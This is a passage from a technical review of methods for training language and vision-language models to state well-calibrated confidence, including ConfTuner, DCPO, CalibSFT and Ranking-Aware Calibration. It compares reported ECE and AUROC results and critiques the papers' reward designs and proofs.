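| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 | 59.8% | 57.5% |
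| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 | 56.7% | 56.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 | 53.9% | 53.3% |

Results were much weaker for Qwen than for the other models. Even on HotpotQA, its training task, ECE fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. Since its accuracy was 29%, an ECE that high means it was still very overconfident.

Accuracy also slipped. On StrategyQA, whose questions require implicit reasoning, it fell by 3 to 6 points for all three models. The loss scores only the confidence tokens, but reducing it changes weights the model also uses to write answers. Llama needed an extra loss term to keep its replies close to the original model's. Without that term, its HotpotQA ECE was 0.07 instead of 0.04, which Li and colleagues attribute to missing confidence scores and repetitive text.

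The method's main advantage is that it takes little compute to train. Training took four minutes on four GPUs, using 2,000 questions with one answer each. SaySelf, an earlier method that samples 100 replies per question to estimate a target confidence, took two hours.

The confidence can also come from a different model than the one that answers. Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train Llama to state confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Llama's average ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.59. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so at least some of what ConfTuner teaches must concern which questions and answers look doubtful.

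### DCPO: two rewards in one reply

Neither method is meant to improve a model's answers. A developer who wants better reasoning will probably use RLVR, and would then need a second stage of training to correct the confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which trains both reasoning and confidence in one run.

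Ma and colleagues first measured what plain GRPO does to confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Mean confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They probably computed this confidence from token probabilities, because the overconfidence figures they give with it match those they report elsewhere for that measure. The model's stated confidence was already very high before training. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as accuracy rose towards the stated level, but its AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, close to chance.

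RLCR changes the reward but still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, even when a sound derivation ends with a badly chosen confidence. For example, four rollouts for one question might include two correct answers with a stated confidence of 90%, one correct answer with 20%, and one wrong answer with 20%. Their RLCR rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.36 and −0.04, with a mean of 0.575. The correct rollout with 20% confidence falls below the mean, so training makes its correct reasoning less likely.

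DCPO splits each reply into a reasoning block, which includes the answer, and a confidence block. The reasoning block gets the usual reward of 1 or 0. The confidence block gets $-\lvert q - T \rvert$, where $T$ is a target built from the binary correctness labels. The algorithm compares each kind of reward separately across the group, which gives two advantages per rollout. A mask then applies each advantage only to the tokens of its own block. GRPO's standard formula gives the following advantages for the four rollouts above.

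| Rollout | RLCR, all tokens | DCPO, reasoning and answer | DCPO, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, states 90% (two of these) | +0.95 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Right, states 20% | −0.49 | +0.58 | −1.69 |
| Wrong, states 20% | −1.40 | −1.73 | +0.19 |

DCPO rewards the correct rollout with low confidence for its reasoning and penalises only its stated confidence. It penalises the wrong rollout for its reasoning, but gives its low confidence a small positive advantage.

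### Does calibration pull against accuracy?

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for keeping the two apart. For a given question, let $R$ be 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to the reply. They make two assumptions. The model is overconfident on this question, so its mean confidence $C$ is above its accuracy, and confidence is positively correlated with correctness across its replies. They then compare the direction of training that raises accuracy with the direction that reduces a calibration loss $\ell$. Using a standard way of comparing directions for probability models (the Fisher metric), the inner product of the two is

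$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

When the model is overconfident, raising $C$ increases the loss, so the first factor is positive. The covariance is also positive, by assumption. The inner product is therefore negative, so the two directions conflict. Raising accuracy makes right replies more common, and because right replies carry more confidence, mean confidence rises when calibration requires it to fall.

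This is consistent with RLCR's theorem that the best policy is both accurate and calibrated. The theorem describes the optimum, where the model is no longer overconfident, while the proposition describes the direction of updates for a model that still is. Accuracy and calibration can therefore conflict during training even though the same policy is best for both, and a run that stops after 120 steps, as these did, may end before the conflict is resolved.

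The proposition explains RLCR's behaviour less well than it first appears to, though. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, stating 90% confidence when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. Its mean confidence is 78%, 38 points above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 50% by making right replies more common, mean confidence rises to 80% and the gap shrinks to 30 points. The proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, so it counts the two-point rise in confidence but not the ten-point rise in accuracy. In this example, each extra point of accuracy adds only 0.2 points of mean confidence, which is the difference between the confidence stated in right and wrong replies. That difference can never exceed one point per point of accuracy, so making right replies more common does not widen the gap.

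The argument is stronger when training lowers mean confidence. If it does so by making confident replies rarer, it also makes right replies rarer. A calibration reward that compared mean confidence with a fixed target could have this effect, but RLCR compares each reply's confidence with whether that reply is right. In the example, its calibration term subtracts 0.01 from the reward for a right reply and 0.49 from the reward for a wrong one, which favours the right reply.

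Where RLCR does lose accuracy, the shared advantage seems a more likely cause, because a poorly chosen confidence adds noise to the training signal for the reasoning. This fits a test by Ma and colleagues, in which removing the separation from DCPO lowered average accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. The test shows that separation helps, but not whether it does so by reducing noise or by removing a systematic conflict.

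### The success rate of a group as a target

A single right-or-wrong mark is a noisy estimate of how likely a model was to succeed. If the model solves a problem half the time, each rollout's mark is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around the true rate. GRPO already samples a group of rollouts for each problem, so the share of right answers in the group estimates the same rate without extra sampling. With the eight rollouts that Ma and colleagues used, that share has a standard deviation of 0.18.

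The group rate also makes the training signal more consistent, because all eight rollouts push the stated confidence towards the same value. When the target is instead each rollout's own correctness, right rollouts push the confidence towards 100% and wrong ones push it towards 0%, even if the model had no way to tell them apart.

But a target shared by the whole group cannot teach the model to give its right replies to a question higher confidence than its wrong ones. DCPO therefore mixes the two:

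$$T = \lambda\,\bar{R} + (1-\lambda)\,R$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's success rate and $R$ is the rollout's own mark. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and three of four rollouts correct, as in the earlier example, the target is 87.5% for each correct rollout and 37.5% for the wrong one.

| Weight on the group rate ($\lambda$) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
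| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 | 60.5% | 0.209 |

The group rate alone gave the worst average calibration. It worked best on MATH-500, the easiest of the five problem sets, with an ECE of 0.04. On AIME 2025, its ECE was 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the mixture.

The confidence reward uses absolute error, which Tan and colleagues note is not a proper scoring rule, and the mixture only partly corrects this flaw. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and cannot tell which of its replies are right. At $\lambda = 0.5$, its target confidence is 85% for right replies and 35% for wrong ones. Absolute error is smallest at the median of the targets, so the model does best to state 85%. If it had a 30% chance of being right, it would do best to state 15%. Squared error would be smallest at the mean of the targets, which is the true 70% or 30%. Ma and colleagues prove that separately trained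 confidence converges to the true success rate, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it does not apply to the reward they used.

### How well the separation works

Ma and colleagues averaged their main results over MATH-500, two years of AIME and two years of the AMC, an easier school competition. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) later trained the same model on the same problems with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO, as baselines for their own method.

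| Qwen3-8B, five sets of mathematics problems | Accuracy (Ma) | ECE (Ma) | Accuracy (Ni) | ECE (Ni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, asked for confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 | 47.3% | 0.508 |
| GRPO, not asked for confidence | 60.4% | – | 63.8% | – |
| GRPO, asked for confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 60.2% | 0.339 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 53.9% | 0.105 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 58.8% | 0.139 |

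In Ma and colleagues' experiments, DCPO lowered ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and was as accurate as plain GRPO. RLCR calibrated nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.139, but differed more clearly in accuracy, scoring 4.3 points below DCPO. Results were similar on the larger Qwen3-14B, where DCPO averaged 64.5% accuracy and RLCR 59.8%, with almost identical ECE. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench v5, DCPO solved 31.4%, compared with 26.7% for RLCR and 32.0% for GRPO.

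Ni and colleagues confirmed that DCPO is more accurate than RLCR, by 4.9 points, but did not reproduce the other results. In their run, DCPO was 5.0 points less accurate than plain GRPO and less well calibrated than RLCR. They had an interest in showing weaknesses in both baselines. Two of the five problem sets contain only 30 problems each but count as much as the others in the average, so differences of a few points may be noise.

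Some of the lost accuracy is unrelated to calibration rewards, because just asking the GRPO model to state a confidence lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points in one study and 3.6 in the other. When the GRPO model was also asked for a confidence, RLCR was only 0.9 points behind it in Ma and colleagues' study, and DCPO was only 1.4 points behind it in Ni and colleagues'. Asking for a confidence is not enough to explain RLCR's 6.3-point deficit in the second study.

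Other researchers have found little or no trade-off. Damani and colleagues saw almost none with RLCR, and *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports no loss of reasoning accuracy from an algebraically equivalent reward. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RLCR's reward lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points on one set of mathematics problems and by about 1 point or less on another. The loss evidently varies with the model and the training set-up, so the gradient argument can't fully explain it.

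Ni and colleagues argue that masking tokens is not enough, because the reasoning and the confidence still depend on the same weights. Their method, CoCal, leaves GRPO unchanged and trains a separate four-layer network to predict correctness from the model's internal activations, using the rollouts and marks that GRPO already produces. Its ECE was 0.096, with no loss of accuracy. However, the confidence comes from this network rather than the model's text, so obtaining it requires access to the activations, and the model's stated confidence remains as poorly calibrated as before.

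The separate network also stayed better calibrated when the subject changed. After the models were trained only on mathematics, ECE on five sets of factual questions was 0.48 for DCPO, 0.35 for RLCR and 0.10 for the better-calibrated version of CoCal. DCPO's stated confidence averaged 78% on questions it got right less than a third of the time.

Rewarding Doubt, ConfTuner and DCPO all still train the model to give a single confidence score, using right-or-wrong grades. DCPO averages these grades over a group of eight replies, which makes the target steadier but doesn't identify the cause of an error. If six of the eight replies are wrong, the group rate is 25% whether the model misread a clock or subtracted incorrectly. A mask like DCPO's could give the tokens that describe the image their own reward, but that would require grading the description, and the checker grades only the final answer.

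## Why trained confidence stays on a few high values: CalibSFT

In RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and DCPO, the model learns from confidence numbers it writes during training, so a model that almost never writes "30%" has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. Wang and colleagues argue that this keeps stated confidence clustered on a few values even after reinforcement learning. Their remedy, CalibSFT, gets the model to use the whole scale through supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example texts) before reinforcement learning.

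### Confidence before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from three small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, on mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR collection. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its replies, and its stated confidence clustered on the same high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) found an even narrower range on trivia questions. Seven models stated at least 95% confidence on an average of 91.7% of their answers, and two of them never went below 50% in more than 500 questions. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Cacioli used one very short prompt, and a fuller one might have produced more varied numbers.

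Larger models also cluster their stated confidence on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 used just three values in 85% of its replies, yet its AUROC was 0.88. A model can therefore rank its answers well with only a few values, provided that right and wrong answers tend to get different ones.

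### Why training is slow to spread the values

Wang and colleagues treat stating a confidence as a choice among a fixed list of values. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of writing value $i$, $u_i$ the expected calibration reward for it, and $J$ the average reward over all values, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient for the value's logit $\eta_i$ has the same form as in ConfTuner:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

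If the model writes a value 1% of the time, the gradient for that value is only a hundredth of its advantage in reward. When one value has probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the sizes of all the gradients add up to at most $2\varepsilon$, because Brier rewards differ by at most 1. For a probability of 0.99, that total is at most 0.02.

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 90% with probability 0.99 and 40% with probability 0.01. The expected Brier reward is −0.49 for stating 90% and −0.24 for stating 40%, so the average is −0.4875. The gradient is about +0.0025 for stating 40% and −0.0025 for stating 90%. If the model stated the two equally often, the gradients would be 25 times as large, at +0.0625 and −0.0625. In practice the model learns from samples, and a value with a 1% chance appears in only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts.

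The bound shows that learning starts slowly, but it doesn't rule out success. The gradient for the better value grows as that value becomes more common. The derivation also gives each value a separate logit, whereas in a real network, updating one number affects others. Small gradients also do no harm if the model already favours the right number for each answer. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, similarly point out that a model can always write the same number for a given reply and still use different numbers for different replies. The problem arises when good and bad replies get the same few numbers.

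The argument does not require the favoured value to be high. In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, the average confidence of Qwen2.5-3B settled near 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. They treated these runs as anomalies and repeated them.

### What RLCR changed on Qwen3-8B

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training, but so did AUROC. The same happened with DCPO and with CoCA, which has the model state its confidence before its answer. Across the three runs, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, while AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

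The finished RLCR model's confidence also adjusted too little to difficulty. Its accuracy on single sampled answers (Pass@1) was 90.8% on Math500 and 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath, a drop of 39.1 points, but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7 points. It was underconfident on the easier set and 23 points overconfident on the harder one. On MinervaMath, RLCR halved the untrained model's ECE, from 0.48 to 0.23, but barely changed its AUROC, from 0.61 to 0.62.

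But MinervaMath is an extreme case. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82, and Fan and colleagues measured a rise from 0.64 to 0.83 in their own RLCR run on the same model. The training curves may be flat partly because the runs discarded any question whose eight rollouts were all right or all wrong, and ranking is harder without the easiest and hardest questions. RLCR can therefore improve ranking, but a falling ECE doesn't guarantee it.

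### How CalibSFT builds its training examples

CalibSFT starts by sampling 50 replies from the untrained model for each of about 37,000 mathematics questions. An automatic checker marks every reply, which gives a success rate for each question.

The next step replaces the confidence in each reply with a target, which is the average of the question's success rate and the reply's own mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong). DCPO uses the same target, but CalibSFT writes it into the text for the model to imitate. If 6 of 8 replies are right, each right reply gets a target of 0.875 and each wrong one gets 0.375.

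The average of the eight targets equals the success rate, 0.75. Wang and colleagues prove that the best single confidence for the question under any strictly proper scoring rule is still its true success probability. But fine-tuning on text trains the model to reproduce the targets as often as they occur, instead of applying a scoring rule to one number. A model that could not tell the eight replies apart would learn to write 0.875 about three quarters of the time and 0.375 otherwise, and its answers would be correct 75% of the time at either confidence. This may be one reason reinforcement learning is still useful after fine-tuning.

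CalibSFT then balances the targets. Qwen3-8B solved many questions every time or never, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues drew 34,900 replies, 349 for each of 100 target values. With equal weights, right replies have targets above 0.5 and wrong replies have targets below it, so half of these examples contain wrong answers. Balancing cut the share of stated confidences at the extremes from 76% to 14%. It slightly lowered AUROC at this stage, from 0.82 to 0.80, so its value depends on how the wider range affects reinforcement learning.

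CalibSFT trains on the stated confidence in every reply, but on the reasoning and answer only in correct replies, because imitating wrong solutions would teach the model bad mathematics. It also averages the loss separately over the reasoning and the confidence, since otherwise thousands of reasoning tokens would outweigh the few that state the confidence.

When Wang and colleagues trained only the confidence tokens, leaving the reasoning out of the loss, accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks fell from 59% to 44%, a much larger drop than ConfTuner or Rewarding Doubt caused. Accuracy stayed at 59% when they also trained on correct reasoning.

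### What the success rate misses

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the success rate alone as the target in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*. In the example above, all eight replies would get 0.75, including the two wrong ones. DCPO's group rate has the same drawback when used alone.

Wang and colleagues compared mixtures by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 2,700 questions of varied difficulty, each with one right and one wrong reply. The results below were measured before any reinforcement learning.

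| Weight on success rate | AUROC, mathematics | Brier score, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.325 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.188 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.177 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.200 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.199 | 0.57 |

The success rate alone still gave an AUROC of 0.73 on mathematics, probably because many of the right–wrong pairs that AUROC counts come from different questions. A model can rank those pairs by difficulty without judging individual replies. In other subjects, AUROC was only 0.57.

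A weight above 0.5 also gives some wrong replies higher targets than some right ones. At 0.75, a right reply to a question with a 10% success rate gets a target of 0.325, while a wrong reply to a question with a 90% success rate gets 0.675. At 0.5, the same two replies get 0.55 and 0.45.

### Results with five training methods

Wang and colleagues ran five reinforcement learning methods on Qwen3-8B with and without CalibSFT: RLCR, Rewarding Doubt, DCPO, CoCA and C3RL. C3RL scores confidence from 0 to 9 and adds a reward based on a reference accuracy. They trained only on mathematics and tested on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. Each cell gives the average without CalibSFT, then with it.

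| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

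Both averages improved for every method, and mean accuracy rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 points elsewhere. But on individual benchmarks, ECE fell in only 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark. The biggest improvements came where the original model was most overconfident. On MinervaMath, DCPO's ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.76.

The better ranking lets a user accept more answers at the same target error rate. Wang and colleagues used half the questions to choose a confidence cut-off that should keep errors among accepted answers to 10%, and tested it on the rest. On mathematics, a user could accept 31% of answers with RLCR alone and 63% with RLCR after CalibSFT, compared with 82% if the ranking were perfect. In other subjects, none of the five original models had a usable cut-off even when the error limit was 20%, while a user could accept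 between 17% and 23% of answers from the CalibSFT versions.

CalibSFT needs the reinforcement learning that follows it. Used alone, it lowered AUROC outside mathematics from 0.66 to 0.61. On GSM8K's easy school problems, it raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.31 while accuracy stayed near 95%, so the balanced targets evidently made the model's stated confidence far too low. RLCR then brought ECE back to 0.03.

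The extra stage also takes a lot of compute. Sampling 50 replies per question took about 147 GPU-hours and the fine-tuning about 9, compared with 127 for RLCR itself. Other training runs on the same model can reuse the replies.

### Is concentration really the cause?

After CalibSFT, the model used a much wider range of confidence values. The three most common values made up 68% of RLCR's replies on mathematics without CalibSFT and 21% with it. This fits the explanation that the model had sampled too few values, but it doesn't isolate that cause, because CalibSFT also teaches the model which answers deserve low confidence. It had already raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.80 before reinforcement learning began. A cleaner test would start reinforcement learning from a model that used the whole confidence scale at random.

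Rodriguez and Rohrbach provide some evidence on the effect of variety alone. When they kept CARE's rewards for variety but removed its comparison across questions, a user could accept 16.3% of mathematics answers at a 5% error tolerance, compared with 0.8% with RLCR and 42.4% with the full method. Variety helped, but most of the gain required training the model to rank answers correctly.

Fan and colleagues attribute the clustering on a few high values to writing confidence as text. In already trained models, they replaced the written number with an average over the digits the model might have written. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for plain GRPO, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 for RLCR. The token probabilities contained information about correctness that the written number had lost. Their method, CREDO, takes the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and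 trains that probability directly. It gave 372 usable cut-offs on mathematics, against 15 for RLCR.

Wang and colleagues tried a similar method that reads confidence from token probabilities. It raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.84, while CalibSFT raised it to 0.86 and using both raised it to 0.88. The problem therefore seems to come partly from writing the number as text, but more from what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

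### When a low ECE hides poor ranking

DCPO's results on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, resemble the earlier example of a model that always states 60%. Without CalibSFT, the model was right on 83.5% of questions and had an ECE of only 0.02. But its AUROC was 0.59, because its confidence stayed close to its overall accuracy whether an answer was right or wrong. Training can produce this result by moving the model's average confidence to match its accuracy, without teaching it to recognise its errors.

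Starting from CalibSFT raised AUROC on DROP to 0.76 but raised ECE to 0.14. The Brier score worsened from 0.133 to 0.165, and accuracy fell by three points. The new model would be the better choice for deciding which answers to check, but not for getting a probability for a typical answer, where the original would be preferable.

The new model's fault is easier to fix. Using answers already marked right or wrong, a developer can fit a curve that converts stated confidences into better-calibrated ones without changing their order, as Rodriguez and Rohrbach do for CARE. No such curve can separate a right answer from a wrong one if the model gave both the same confidence, so Cacioli recommends checking the spread of stated values before calibrating them.

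## Making one score respond to the image: Ranking-Aware Calibration

A correction curve works only when the model is given images similar to those used to fit the curve. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) had Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open VLM, name the dish in 100 photographs from four options. On clear photographs, the model was right 99% of the time but stated about 90% confidence, so the fitted correction raised its confidence, and ECE fell from 0.09 to almost zero. In simulated severe low light, accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below chance, but the model still stated 87% confidence. The same correction then raised ECE from 0.65 to 0.76.

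Ranking-Aware Calibration (RAC) tries to avoid this by training the model itself to state less confidence when the image is worse. The model still gives only one overall confidence score.

### Confidence that ignores the image

Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways, at three strengths each. Average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% throughout. Token probability was a better guide to whether an answer was correct when the damage was moderate. Under strong glare, where the model made 13 errors, token probability had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. In severe low light, the AUROC for token probability was only 0.62. Token probability can also saturate. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the token-based confidence of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed near 0.999 on a standard set of questions about photographs.

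Larger models have this problem too. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on a few dozen images with increasing noise, blur and compression. ECE rose as the images got worse because the models' confidence fell too little. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V correctly named an ear tag with 95% confidence. After the researchers added some noise to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

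Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, compared types of model on a larger scale. Their tests included IsoBench, which presents the same problem as an image or as text (for example, a mathematical function as a graph or as an equation), and MathVision, which consists of competition problems with diagrams.

| Model | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE | IsoBench ECE, image | IsoBench ECE, text |
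|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56.0% | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 52.4% | 0.327 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 51.0% | 0.447 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.0% | 0.535 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.8% | 0.580 | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.9% | 0.660 | 0.467 | 0.284 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so its mean confidence is the sum of its accuracy and ECE. On MathVision, this sum is about 96% for o1 and 91% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although o1 was right twice as often. For o3, the sum is 67%.

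The two best-calibrated models, o3 and o4-mini, can manipulate images as part of their reasoning, and Xuan and colleagues suggest that this ability improves calibration. But both come from OpenAI, which has not published how it trained them, so other differences in training could explain the result equally well.

Xuan and colleagues also tried a two-stage prompt. The model first describes the image and states its confidence in the description. It then answers the question and states a final confidence that takes the first one into account. On IsoBench images, ECE fell from 0.467 to 0.424 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.431 to 0.365 for the 72B model. About half of the larger model's improvement came from its accuracy, which rose from 53.7% to 57.0%. Its mean confidence, again estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, fell only from about 97% to 94%, so prompting alone evidently isn't enough to correct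 these models' overconfidence.

### Rewarding a drop in confidence

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of images, an original and a copy with noise added. According to the paper's supplement, they decided where to place the noise by using the attention maps of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, to find the regions that carry most of the meaning. They did this for 1,936 questions.

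Their confidence measure comes from token probabilities, not from a stated number. It averages over the whole reply, and in their examples it lies between about 15 and 17, with higher values meaning more certainty. If $C$ is the confidence with the original image, $C'$ the confidence with the noisy copy, $\hat{C}$ a normalised version of $C$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence reward is

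$$\alpha\tanh\big(\beta(C - C')\big) + (2y - 1)\,\hat{C}$$

The first term rewards the model for being more confident with the original image than with the copy. The second adds the model's confidence to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong.

Before training, confidence on MathVision hardly changed when the images were damaged. It fell by 0.32 with noise and 0.24 when something covered part of the image, and rose slightly when the viewpoint changed or a mosaic blurred the picture. After training, it fell by between 0.86 and 1.39 in all four cases. But on the original images, ECE improved only from 0.65 to 0.62, and AUROC from 0.55 to 0.59. Accuracy also rose by about three points, which may account for the whole improvement in ECE.

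The second term of the reward is a likely reason. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the term's expected value is $(2p - 1)\hat{C}$. At $p = 0.6$ that is $0.2\hat{C}$, which is highest at full confidence, so the term rewards exaggeration, as the absolute error in DCPO does. The first term can't correct this because it depends only on the difference between two confidences.

### RAC's two comparisons

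Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to stated confidence and add a comparison between answers. Their method, RAC, builds on GRPO and samples eight rollouts per question, each containing reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The ranking loss takes every pair of rollouts for the same question in which one is right and the other wrong. If the right one states $c_r$ and the wrong one $c_w$, the loss is

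$$\max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (c_r - c_w)\big)$$

Suppose one rollout reads the Tokyo clock correctly, answers 12:40 and states 70% confidence, while another mixes up the hands, answers 10:50 and states 80%. The loss is the required margin of 0.05 plus the 0.10 by which the wrong answer's confidence is higher, for a total of 0.15. If the confidences were swapped, the right answer's confidence would be higher by 0.10, which is more than the margin, so the loss would be zero.

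These are the pairs that AUROC counts, limited to replies to one question. The loss therefore trains the model to give correct replies higher confidence than incorrect ones to the same question, which a group success rate cannot do because it is the same for every reply in the group. Unlike CARE, the loss doesn't compare answers to different questions.

The second loss compares a clean image with a corrupted copy, while the question stays the same. The severity $s$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (the heaviest damage). If the model states $c_0$ with the clean image and $c_s$ with the copy, the loss is

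$$\max\big(0,\; c_s - c_0 + m + \alpha s\big)$$

The required gap in confidence, $m + \alpha s$, grows with the severity $s$ of the damage. The paper gives no values for $m$ and $\alpha$, so this example uses 0.05 and 0.2. A model states 80% confidence with the clean clock photograph and 75% with a copy at severity 0.4. The gap should be 0.13 but is only 0.05, so the loss is 0.08. If the model stated the same confidences with a copy at severity 0.2, the required gap would be 0.09 and the loss would be 0.04.

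This second loss does not depend on whether the answers are right. RAC pairs the first clean rollout with the first corrupted one, the second with the second, and so on. If the clean rollout is wrong and states 30% confidence, while the corrupted one is right and states 80%, the loss at severity 0.4 is 0.63, even though the wrong answer has the lower confidence.

RAC turns both losses into penalties on individual rollouts, weighted 0.2 for ranking and 0.3 for corruption, and adds them to the usual rewards for correct answers and formatting. As in RLCR, a badly chosen confidence therefore also lowers the reward for good reasoning in the same rollout.

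### What the training changed

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-3.5-8B on multiple-choice questions about science, geometry and common sense. They corrupted copies of the images in eight ways: three types of noise, fog, changes in brightness, changes in contrast, local warping and JPEG compression. Half of the corrupted copies had severity 0.2, 40% had 0.4 and the rest had 0.6. The tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks with the same eight kinds of corruption at up to full severity, so they don't show how the models handle kinds that weren't in training.

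The figures below are averages over clean, mildly damaged and severely damaged images.

| Training | 3B accuracy | 3B ECE | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | InternVL accuracy | InternVL ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.4% | 0.329 | 62.6% | 0.330 | 43.8% | 0.359 |
| GRPO and corruption loss | 50.8% | 0.305 | 62.0% | 0.305 | 52.0% | 0.358 |
| GRPO and ranking loss | 54.4% | 0.340 | 65.6% | 0.340 | 55.7% | 0.336 |
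| RAC (both losses) | 58.0% | 0.294 | 63.4% | 0.284 | 54.4% | 0.311 |

On the two Qwen models, the corruption loss improved calibration and left accuracy almost unchanged, while the ranking loss raised accuracy and slightly worsened calibration. Cui and colleagues conclude that the losses complement each other, and that learning to rank solutions also teaches the model to find better ones. On InternVL, by contrast, the corruption loss alone raised accuracy by eight points and did not improve ECE, which suggests that the GRPO baseline was weak.

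The ranking-only results for the Qwen models also need checking. For both models, on clean, mildly damaged and severely damaged images, accuracy is exactly 0.030 higher than with GRPO, and ECE and the Brier score are each exactly 0.010 higher. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce 18 differences this regular. Until someone reproduces these results, they are only weak evidence that ranking alone raises accuracy on these models.

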